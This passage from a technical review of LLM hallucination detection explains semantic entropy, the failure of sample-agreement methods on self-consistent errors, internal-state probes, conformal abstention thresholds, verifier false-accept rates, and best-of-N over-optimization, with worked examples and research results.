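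$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

This simple version needs only the text. The standard version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, and performs about as well.

The bridge samples form five groups, with 13, 7, 3, 1 and 1 members if "I don't know" counts as a group. Their entropy is

$$-(0.52\ln 0.52 + 0.28\ln 0.28 + 0.12\ln 0.12 + 2\times 0.04\ln 0.04) \approx 1.21$$

The entropy would be 0 if all 25 samples had given 1928, and about 3.22 if all 25 had been different. A system flags the question when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

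Without the grouping step, 25 different sentences that all give the same year would look like 25 different answers. But grouping can go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 gave "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to give correct answers higher warning scores than false ones.

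Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy without grouping by meaning averaged 0.69.

### Why a unanimous error gives no warning

When every sample gives the same false answer, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower. The false answer ties with correct answers that are also unanimous and looks safer than all the others. If a share $u$ of the correct answers is unanimous, the AUROC for unanimous errors is therefore

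$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{u}{2}$$

which can't exceed 0.5.

Tan and colleagues measured this on two sets of factual questions with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built one test set with errors that varied between samples and another with self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time. The two test sets matched in number of errors and in number of correct answers. The table shows the range of AUROC for several kinds of detector.

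| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes of two models' internal states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The formula gives the lowest figure for semantic entropy, 0.36, if about 73% of the correct answers were unanimous. The figures slightly above 0.5 probably arose because the detector drew its own ten samples, which did not always match even on these questions.

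Semantic entropy fails here partly by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the errors for their lack of disagreement. Darshan and colleagues (2026) examined this circularity in *The Detectability Gap*. They drew three samples per question from four small models and separated errors with a repeated false answer from errors where all three answers differed. Disagreement detected the repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.34–0.55 and the varying ones with an AUROC of 0.80–0.96. When they kept the same groups but measured how much the full responses differed in wording or meaning, the AUROC gap between the groups shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29.

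Those measures still compare samples, so Darshan and colleagues also tried a detector that uses only one response at a time. Two of the models were diffusion models, which produce text by filling in masked words over many steps. The detector used the timing and confidence of those steps. Repeated errors were harder to detect in all six combinations of model and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in four. Even so, the AUROC for repeated errors was 0.60–0.79, so a single response can contain evidence of an error that comparing samples would miss.

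Tan and colleagues' results for other detectors support the same conclusion. Detectors that use token probabilities or the model's own verdict don't compare samples, but they also did worse on self-consistent errors. A model that always gives the same false answer tends to assign it a high probability and to judge it correct when asked to check it.

Long answers have a related problem, because after one false statement, sampled continuations can agree on others that fit it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. It was 28–34% lower on claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a series. The later claims were almost four times as numerous as the first ones, so semantic entropy was weakest as a detector where most of the false statements were.

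### Reading a second model's internal states

The most accurate detectors in the table use a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked as correct or false. Tan and colleagues added a second probe, trained on the internal states of a different model as it reads the question and the first model's answer. They then combined the two scores:

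$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

The researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ on a separate set of questions. The second model processes the answer only once and generates no text, so using it takes much less compute than drawing 10 or 20 more samples.

The second model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by an average of 0.06 when Tan and colleagues tested the probes on the same kind of questions used in training, and by an average of 0.08 when they trained the probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, or the reverse. It helped in all 16 comparisons, but by only 0.01 in one.

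Some of the gain probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from another developer, raised it to 0.845, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight was $\lambda = 1$, so the combined detector gave the first model no weight.

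A different model can also avoid errors that the first one repeats across samples. Darshan and colleagues found 248 questions on which the diffusion model LLaDA repeated a false answer and another diffusion model, Dream, was also wrong. Dream's false answers varied on 181 of these, so disagreement among its samples could have signaled an error. A second model does not help where both have learned the same falsehood. A probe needs access to a model's internal states, which companies rarely give users of their commercial models.

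### How detectors compare in 2026

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, testing every detector on the same responses from four open models. The table shows the AUROC on question answering, averaged over eight datasets. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of a response were under the model that generated it. The MIND detector uses the model's internal states.

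| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT (better of two versions) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Perplexity needs only one response, yet it did at least as well as both sampling methods on all four models. The best detectors based on internal states reached 0.78–0.82, but others did worse than SelfCheckGPT.

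Semantic entropy did much worse in the tests by Li and colleagues than in those by Farquhar and colleagues. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question instead of ten, used newer models, and included multiple choice and reading comprehension datasets, where errors may vary less. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

Some newer detectors don't sample further answers. In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade an answer against several weighted criteria, such as factual accuracy and consistency of dates. In one example, it gave the lowest score to the answer that Norway hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics, with the explanation that they took place in St. Moritz, Switzerland. The system grades each answer several times and averages the scores, which reduces random variation.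 But if the grading model has learned the same falsehood as the model it checks, it will tend to approve that falsehood each time.

### Answering only when enough samples agree

The simplest way to act on disagreement is to abstain when the vote share falls below a set threshold. In the 60/40 example, a model is right 90% of the time on easy yes/no questions and 20% of the time on hard ones. The table shows the expected results across all questions, with 25 samples per question.

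| Votes needed to answer | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (plain vote) | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| 20 | 58.0% | 24.7% | 17.3% |
| 23 | 32.2% | 3.9% | 63.8% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 0.2% | 95.5% |

Requiring 20 votes removes more than a third of the false answers and only two percentage points of correct ones. At least 80% of the samples agree on each false answer that remains, and 30% of the answers the system gives are still false. Requiring 23 votes removes most of the remaining false answers but also withholds almost half of the correct ones.

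A higher threshold helps in this example because true answers get about 90% of the votes and false ones about 80%. If the false answers also got 90%, every threshold would withhold the same proportion of true and false answers. Raising the threshold would then make the system answer fewer questions, but 40% of its answers would still be false.

Scattered errors are much easier to remove. Suppose the hard questions ask for a date, and the model gives each of ten false dates in 10% of its samples. A plain vote returns a false answer to all of these questions. But a single date would almost never get 20 of 25 votes, so the threshold cuts false answers from 40% of all questions to almost none. Correct answers fall from 60% to 58%, as before.

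Counting "I don't know" as a vote can turn many false answers into abstentions, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Requiring the top answer to appear in a minimum share of the samples can do this even if no sample contains an abstention. When some do, the total should include them, so that a few matching answers among many abstentions can't pass the threshold.

Any of these rules will withhold some correct answers. On the bridge question, an 80% threshold blocks 1928, which has 52% of the samples. If the correct answer, 1931, had won with the same 13 votes, the rule would have blocked it too. Ganesh and colleagues found that detection methods mostly measure consistency rather than correctness, so they also flag answers that are right but unstable.

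Telling a model to abstain when unsure also has a drawback. In tests reported in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), older OpenAI models gave false answers to 30–50% of the items without such an instruction. The instruction reduced GPT-4o's false answers to zero, but the model then declined 10% of the questions it had enough information to answer.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

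A developer can choose the threshold by testing it on questions with known answers. Conformal methods do this in a way that guarantees a limit on the average hallucination rate. In a standard version, the developer runs the system on $n$ calibration questions and counts the false answers, $F(t)$, at each threshold $t$. The chosen threshold is the lowest one for which

$$\frac{F(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

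where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable hallucination rate. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the system answers the next question falsely. The guarantee requires that new questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions, and that raising the threshold never adds false answers.

With 1,000 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the system may give at most 49 false answers. If the questions match the 60/40 example, it would give about 94 false answers on average at a threshold of 22 votes and 39 at a threshold of 23. The method would therefore usually set the threshold at 23, and the system would answer only 36% of questions.

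*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applies this kind of calibration to agreement among samples, using the model itself to rate how similar its answers are. The method kept the hallucination rate within the chosen limit on several sets of factual questions. On a dataset with long responses, it abstained much less often than methods based on token probabilities. One measure of agreement in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) is how strongly, on average, other samples imply the answer.

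Such a guarantee still holds when a model repeats its errors, but the system may meet it by answering very few questions. Suppose false answers to the hard questions also get 90% of the votes on average. The system must then require a unanimous vote to keep false answers below 5%, and it correctly answers just 4.3% of questions instead of 60%.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees both how often the system answers and how often it is right. The method uses the model's confidence, adjusted with information from its internal states, instead of agreement among samples. In the experiments, 75% of the answers the system gave were correct.

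The limit also applies to an average over questions, not to each answer. At 23 votes in the 60/40 example, the system answers 3.9% of all questions falsely, but about 11% of the answers users see are false. The limit can fail completely if the questions change. If the developer calibrated on easy questions alone, a bare majority would pass the test, because votes on those questions are almost never wrong. On the full mix, the system would then answer 40% of questions falsely.

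### Sending doubtful questions elsewhere

Farquhar and colleagues suggest using high semantic entropy to trigger a search for evidence, which can be more useful than abstaining. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a "safety gate" for medical use, on the grounds that answers are more trustworthy when samples agree. Such a gate would miss some dangerous errors. For example, it could easily pass the answer of the model that recommended tetracycline to a pregnant woman regardless of the order of the options.

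Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predicted how other models would vote much better than they predicted which answer was correct. The researchers propose treating consensus as a warning and using these predictions to identify high-risk questions, which the system would then send to a search tool, another program or a person. They did not test the proposal.

However, models also agree on questions they answer correctly. In the 60/40 example, 82.7% of questions have an answer with at least 20 of 25 votes, and 70% of those answers are right. Searching for evidence on all of these questions would catch the confident errors but would avoid few searches compared with searching every time. A system would need to combine predicted consensus with other information, such as the subject of the question or the harm a false answer could do.

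Searching when agreement is low requires fewer searches. In the same example, this rule would flag 17.3% of questions, and the vote would have been wrong on almost nine in ten of them. It would still miss the 24.7% of questions with a confident false answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) concludes that comparison with outside evidence is the most direct way to detect errors that come from false knowledge.

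Cost limits how many answers a system can check. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five judging models that came close to or matched a large language model at spotting factual errors, for 0.5–10% of the cost. They did worse on errors of logic. A system could run a cheap judge on every answer, including those on which all the samples agree, and send only the doubtful cases to a more expensive judge.

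### Telling users about the vote

A system that votes should show users how the samples were divided, not just which answer won. For the bridge question, it could report that 13 of 25 samples from one model gave 1928, seven gave 1931, and the rest gave other years or no answer. A user would then know to check the date and would have the correct year among the candidates.

An answer's vote share can differ from its chance of being right, though "80% agreement" is easy to misread as an 80% chance. In the 60/40 example, an answer with exactly 20 of 25 votes is correct only 33% of the time, because most answers with that share come from the hard questions. An answer with exactly 23 votes is correct 85% of the time.

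A developer can measure these figures on questions with known answers and report them alongside the votes, in a note such as "In tests on similar questions, answers with this much agreement were right 33% of the time." The figure is only reliable if the test questions resemble the user's question. For a medical question, the figure should come from medical test questions, because agreement among a model's samples can be a much weaker sign of a correct answer there than on general trivia.

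## Checking sampled answers: what a verifier adds and what it lets through

When a model repeats the same falsehood, comparing its samples won't expose the error, but a verifier can, because it checks each answer separately. In the bridge example, 1931 appeared in only seven of 25 samples and lost the vote, but a check against the town's records could still have identified it as correct. Most checks make mistakes, though, and every extra sample is another chance for a false answer to pass.

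### What a sound check can do

A check is sound if it never accepts a false answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. With a sound check, a system can draw samples until one passes and return it, so it never returns a false answer. Its accuracy then approaches coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct.

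A sound check may still reject some correct answers, so the system needs more samples. If a model is right 1% of the time and the check accepts 95% of correct answers, the system has a 62% chance of returning a correct answer after 100 draws, and otherwise returns no answer. With 500 draws, the chance rises to 99%.

Few checks outside formal mathematics are sound. A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program that fails on other inputs can pass. A language model used as a judge may have learned the same falsehood as the model it checks. Stroebl and colleagues list 20 published systems that use verifiers. Eight have a sound check, and all eight use a proof checker. No comparable program exists for checking everyday facts, such as the date a bridge opened.

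### What share of accepted answers is correct

Let $p$ be the chance that a sample is correct, $t$ the chance that the check accepts a correct sample, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a false one. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability $pt$, and both false and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

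Suppose each sampled answer to a hard question is correct with probability $p = 0.01$, and the verifier passes 95% of correct answers ($t = 0.95$) and 5% of false ones ($f = 0.05$). The system gives no answer if nothing passes. With one draw, it gives a correct answer 1% of the time, a false one 5% of the time, and no answer 94% of the time. If it can draw up to 100 times, stopping at the first answer that passes, it gives a correct answer 16% of the time and a false one 84% of the time.

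Repeated sampling raises the hallucination rate from 5% to 84%, although neither the model nor the check has changed. The check is still useful to someone who must have an answer, because an unchecked sample would be false 99% of the time. It does harm when giving no answer would have been acceptable, because the extra samples mostly replace abstentions with false answers.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of returning a correct answer after up to $N$ draws:

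$$S_N = \frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = pt+(1-p)f$$

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on $N$. The second is the chance that at least one sample passes, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. Taking more samples therefore makes the system more likely to return an answer without changing how likely that answer is to be correct.

The same check works well on questions the model often gets right. At $p = 0.6$, about 97% of accepted answers are correct. At $p = 0.01$, reaching 90% would require a check that accepts only about one false answer in a thousand.

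The false-accept rate can also vary between false answers to the same question. On the bridge question, a vote returns 1928. With a check that accepts the correct year, 1931, with probability $t = 0.95$ and each false year with probability $f = 0.05$, the system would return 1931 about 89% of the time. But if the check is a language model that is prone to the same error and accepts 1928 in 80% of cases, the system returns 1931 only 39% of the time.

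### Resampling until a test passes

Stroebl and colleagues studied this problem with programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to establish which programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

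Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024. Such a model can't match GPT-4o's accuracy by resampling, however many programs it writes.

Wrong programs also made up a growing share of the results as the number of attempts increased, even though each attempt was a fresh draw. This happened because a model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

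A small invented example has the same pattern. On 60% of questions a model is right 60% of the time, and on the other 40% it is right 1% of the time. The check again has $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$. The last column gives the average score per question if a correct answer earns 1 point, a false one loses 4, and giving no answer scores 0.

| Draws allowed | Correct | False | No answer | False share of answers given | Score |
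|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 3.2% | 62.2% | 8% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 5.5% | 45.5% | 10% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 10.8% | 30.2% | 15% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 64.4% | 35.5% | 0.1% | 36% | −0.78 |

Accuracy never falls, so a benchmark that doesn't penalize false answers would favor 100 draws. With the penalty, two draws are best. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern on HumanEval. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best. The right penalty depends on the application, and they did not estimate it for any real product.

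Iyengar later measured how often wrong programs pass, which is $f$ in the formula. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and it generally rose with the model's accuracy. A stronger model can have a higher $f$ and still have a smaller share of wrong programs among those accepted. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program, about 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

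A similar effect appeared when the verifiers were reward models, which score each answer. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models passed a larger share of the wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than from the 8-billion-parameter version. The effect disappeared when Iyengar set the passing score separately for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A developer who replaces the model that writes the answers should therefore test the verifier again.

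Rejecting correct answers can also do harm when there are few samples. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an agent solved 32.5% in one attempt. Filtering its solutions through a language-model judge lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct solutions and the agent had no second attempt. The filter may still have kept wrong solutions from reaching users, but the solve rate doesn't measure that.

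Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates the rates in the formula from a small set of tasks with known answers, then chooses how many samples to draw and how much to verify. On new tasks, its best versions came within 0.7 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in one or more settings.

### Asking the judge more than once

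If one judgment is unreliable, a system can collect several and take a vote. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* proves that errors then fall exponentially, under certain assumptions. The method is for fixed tasks with a definite answer, such as finding a particular word in a supplied text. The system runs the same prompt $N$ times in fresh conversations, and a judging model accepts or rejects each output. For every accepted output, the system collects $K$ more judgments and keeps the output if most are favorable. It returns one of the remaining outputs at random.

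The first theorem concerns the chance that the judge accepts nothing, which the paper calls failure:

$$\Pr(\text{nothing accepted}) = (1-s)^N$$

The failure rate does fall exponentially with $N$, but a false answer that the judge accepts also prevents a failure. In the example with $p = 0.01$, the failure rate after 100 draws is only 0.2%, even though the system returns a false answer 84% of the time.

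The second theorem gives the share of false answers among the outputs that survive both stages. If the majority of $K$ judgments accepts a correct answer with probability $T_K$ and a false one with probability $F_K$, this share is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,f\,F_K}{p\,t\,T_K+(1-p)\,f\,F_K}$$

When $f$ is below one half and the judgments are independent, $F_K$ is at most $e^{-2K(1/2-f)^2}$. Repeated judging can then greatly reduce the share of surviving answers that are false, which drawing more answers does not do. With $p = 0.01$, $t = 0.75$ and $f = 0.25$, one extra judgment leaves 92% of the surviving answers false, but 17 extra judgments reduce this to 29%.

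The proof assumes that the runs and the judgments are independent, with the same rates throughout. Separate runs of one prompt come close to this, but judgments may not, because a judge can be right on most answers and still be reliably wrong on some. An average $f$ of 25% could mean that the judge has a 10% chance of accepting each answer in a group that makes up 80% of false answers, and an 85% chance of accepting each of the rest. A vote over 17 judgments would reject nearly all of the first group and accept nearly all of the second. It would accept about 20% of false answers, instead of the 1.2% predicted under the proof's assumptions, and more judgments would not help. The guarantee requires a judge that is right more often than not on each question, which an average over many questions can't establish.

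The paper's experiments could not test this assumption because they used simulated errors that followed it. Qwen3-4B extracted words from short texts, and a synthetic judge took the true verdict and reversed it 25% of the time, independently for each judgment. As expected, the results matched the formulas.

Real judges behave differently. Iyengar analyzed verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Replacing one judgment with a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Wrong answers gained proportionally more, which is exactly the condition under which extra judgments lower the share of accepted answers that are correct:

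$$\frac{F_K}{F_1} > \frac{T_K}{T_1}$$

That comparison pools all the problems. Problem by problem, the extra judgments lowered the share on 61% of MATH-500 problems, and the average barely moved. On the science questions of GPQA, they worked as intended. The verifier accepted wrong answers a quarter less often and correct ones 7% more often, and with 64 sampled answers the system's accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points. To find out which case applies, a developer needs the verifier's verdicts on questions with known answers.

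### Best-of-N and the errors of the scorer

The scorer in best-of-N is usually a reward model. Developers typically train it on judgments about which responses are better, so its scores only approximate correctness. A false answer can get a high score for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as its formatting. Such an answer may not appear among four samples, but it probably will among 500, and best-of-N selects it. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

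Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why accuracy can rise and then fall as more samples are drawn. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of false answers follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. A random correct answer beats a random false one 71% of the time. Yet scores above 3 are equally common in both groups, and a false answer is about 110 times as likely as a correct one to score above 6. With more samples, the highest score rises into the range where false answers dominate.

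For two bell curves like these, let $d$ be the difference between the means divided by the difference between the standard deviations. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

$$n^\star = e^{d^2/2}$$

samples. In the example $d = 1/0.5 = 2$, so this is about seven. If the scores of false answers had a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.5, it would be about 260. In either case accuracy eventually tends to zero, even though correct answers score higher on average.

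Yano and colleagues then scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong responses often varied more, as the explanation requires. As samples were added, accuracy fell in some settings and rose slowly or leveled off in others.

Their remedy estimates $n^\star$ during sampling and stops when it reaches that number. It fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the higher-scoring one as the correct answers. With a reward model that was especially prone to over-optimization, this improved accuracy on the affected datasets and saved computation, but it gave no gain where accuracy was still rising. The rule would also fail if the reward model scored a common misconception above the truth, because the higher-scoring curve would then contain the false answers.

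The losses can be large. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 samples from Llama 3.2 3B and selected one with a reward model. They also tested a correction called caution, which trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal states on ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses. Caution subtracts the prediction error from the reward model's score, so unusual responses need a higher score to be selected. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512.

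| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the losses on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On two of the three benchmarks, choosing the most typical response worked better alone than in combination with the reward model, so the reward model was evidently a poor guide on those tasks. The MATH-500 scores are strangely low, given that the smaller Llama 3.2 1B scored 27% with one sample in the logs described earlier. The grading software may have missed correct answers in an unexpected format, in which case part of the decline could reflect formatting.

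Caution protects against unusual responses that the scorer rates too highly. It protects less against misconceptions, because a false answer that the model gives most of the time is a typical response.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can get worse once $N$ passes a critical value. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how far the selection can move from the model's usual responses, and they prove that its performance doesn't decline as samples are added. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative, because it can also exclude unusual responses that are better. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-n, which can be adjusted between choosing a sample at random and choosing the top-scoring one.

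No such correction can fully make up for a bad scorer. Huang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the loss any method can guarantee, which grows with the scorer's average error and with how rare good answers are among the model's samples. Changing the scorer doesn't always help either. In Iyengar's analysis, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of weak verifiers gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with roughly 81% from accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, the same rule gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% from a single judge.

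### Choosing by the model's own confidence

A system can also use the probabilities the model gave its own tokens instead of a separate scorer. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) presents one such method, DeepConf, which monitors confidence while the model reasons and stops a line of reasoning when confidence falls below a threshold. It then takes a vote among the completed answers, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. The strictest version counts only the 10% with the highest confidence. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) describes the early stopping as a way to save computation while maintaining accuracy.

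Accuracy depends on how a system uses the confidence scores. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared two uses of self-certainty scores on the same sets of 256 samples. Ranking the samples by certainty and giving higher ranks more weight in a vote yielded 79.6% accuracy, while returning the single most certain sample (best-of-N) yielded 73.9%. An answer still needs support from many samples to win a weighted vote, whereas best-of-N can return a wrong answer because of one unusually confident sample.

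Even the weighted vote may add little to a plain one. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of confidence method, dataset and model, and none was reliably more accurate than majority voting after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Within the same model, a high probability for the answer was a sign of correctness when reasoning was off and a sign of error when reasoning was on.

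*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) offers an explanation for factual questions. It scored each answer with a probe of the model's internal states, like those described earlier. The probe was good at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but much worse at ranking different answers to the same question, with an AUROC of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as voting and far below coverage. The probe could therefore help a system decide when to abstain, but not which answer to give.

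A model's rating of an answer can also be inflated when the answer is presented as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answer when it was attributed to the model and when it was attributed to the user. Confidence was generally higher when the answer was attributed to the model, largely regardless of whether it was correct. For some false answers, confidence rose from close to zero under the user's name to as high as 60% under the model's. A self-check might do better if the prompt attributes the answer to someone else.

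### Checks that bring in new evidence

A judge or confidence score that relies on the model's memory cannot supply a fact the model never learned, as the information limit described earlier implies, but a search can. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of search with GPT-5-mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of obscure facts whose answers lie in a fixed, human-checked collection of documents. They increased the amount of reasoning both with and without a search tool.

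With search, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0%, and the hallucination rate fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. The share of the model's answers that were false fell from about 29% to 13%. Abstentions also fell slightly, from 42.2% to 39.0%, so the improvement did not come from answering fewer questions. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy stayed the same and its hallucination rate rose by more than 10 points.

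This experiment varied the length of reasoning, not the number of samples. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, studied repeated sampling with search, partly on the same benchmark. Their method breaks a question into separate requirements. For an invented question about a novelist who was born in Oslo, trained as a doctor and won a certain prize, it would check each sampled name against all three. The model searches for evidence on each requirement and labels it "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". The score of an answer is the share of its $m$ requirements that have support:

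$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number supported}}{m}$$

The system returns the answer with the highest score, and it stops early if an answer meets every requirement.

On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5-mini answered correctly 49.5% of the time with a single search. With FineVerify, its accuracy rose to 60.5% with four samples and 70.0% with 16. Majority voting over four samples left accuracy at 49.5%, and adding more samples barely changed it, because correct answers were rare among many plausible wrong ones. Across four benchmarks, FineVerify with four samples raised GPT-5-mini's average accuracy from 59.2% to 67.4% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 71.3% to 76.9%.

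The advantage over simpler methods was smaller. Asking the same model to combine the four answers into one gave 66.3% and 76.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on checking each requirement. The advantage on BrowseComp-Plus grew with more samples, as the other methods leveled off.

When a correct answer was among GPT-5-mini's four samples on BrowseComp-Plus, FineVerify selected it 99.2% of the time. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from questions where no sample was correct. The system still returns its highest-scoring answer in such cases, and the tests measured accuracy, not hallucination. A stricter version could abstain unless it finds support for every requirement. This would probably remove many false answers, but also some correct ones for which the search found too little evidence.

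### How retrieval can fail

A check that searches for evidence can still be unreliable, for example if it treats missing evidence as support. In a FineVerify experiment, scoring "not found" the same as "supported" lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.5% to 50.5%, which erased almost all of the gain over a single search.

False answers can also meet many of the requirements. In a small sample of wrong answers, the model marked 43% of the requirements as supported for GPT-5-mini and 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of these labels were right, because a wrong answer may match everything in a question except one date. A check that gives only an overall impression can easily miss that mismatch.

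Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the labels, but the errors that let false answers through are those on wrong answers. Among requirements that the evidence didn't support, GPT-5-mini wrongly approved one of 35 and Gemini 3 Flash four of 20. These samples are too small for a precise estimate, but they show that the false-accept rate can be much higher than the overall agreement rate suggests.

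Accurate documents can still mislead if they concern different people. One BrowseComp-Plus question assumed that the author of a 2023 article about an animated film had also won an architecture medal. FineVerify found no evidence that the author and the medalist were the same person, and a human check confirmed that they only shared a name. Across 200 questions, FineVerify helped the researchers find ten such errors in the questions or answer key. A simpler search could have found the name in both places and reported a match.

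A model can also ignore or contradict a passage it has retrieved. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites earlier studies in which models added claims absent from the retrieved text, and attributes such errors partly to long inputs and to conflicts between the text and what the model learned in training. A system can reduce this risk by checking the final answer against the passage.

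BrowseComp-Plus avoids some problems of the open web, where relevant pages may be missing or may repeat a model's false answer. On xbench-DeepSearch, another benchmark, GPT-5-mini searched the live web, and FineVerify chose a correct answer in only 80.3% of the cases where one was available. The questions also differed, so the live web may not explain this result. When several samples rely on the same web page, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence, and a verifier that consults that page will accept the page's errors every time.

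## Training a model on its own majority answers

A vote on the bridge question doesn't change the model, which would still give the correct year, 1931, in 28% of its samples the next time someone asked. Some researchers also train the model on the winning answer, called a pseudo-label, as if it were correct. If that answer is false, training can make the model give it more often.

### How test-time reinforcement learning works

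Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether an answer matches a known solution. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), used a vote instead:

1. Draw 64 samples for a question.
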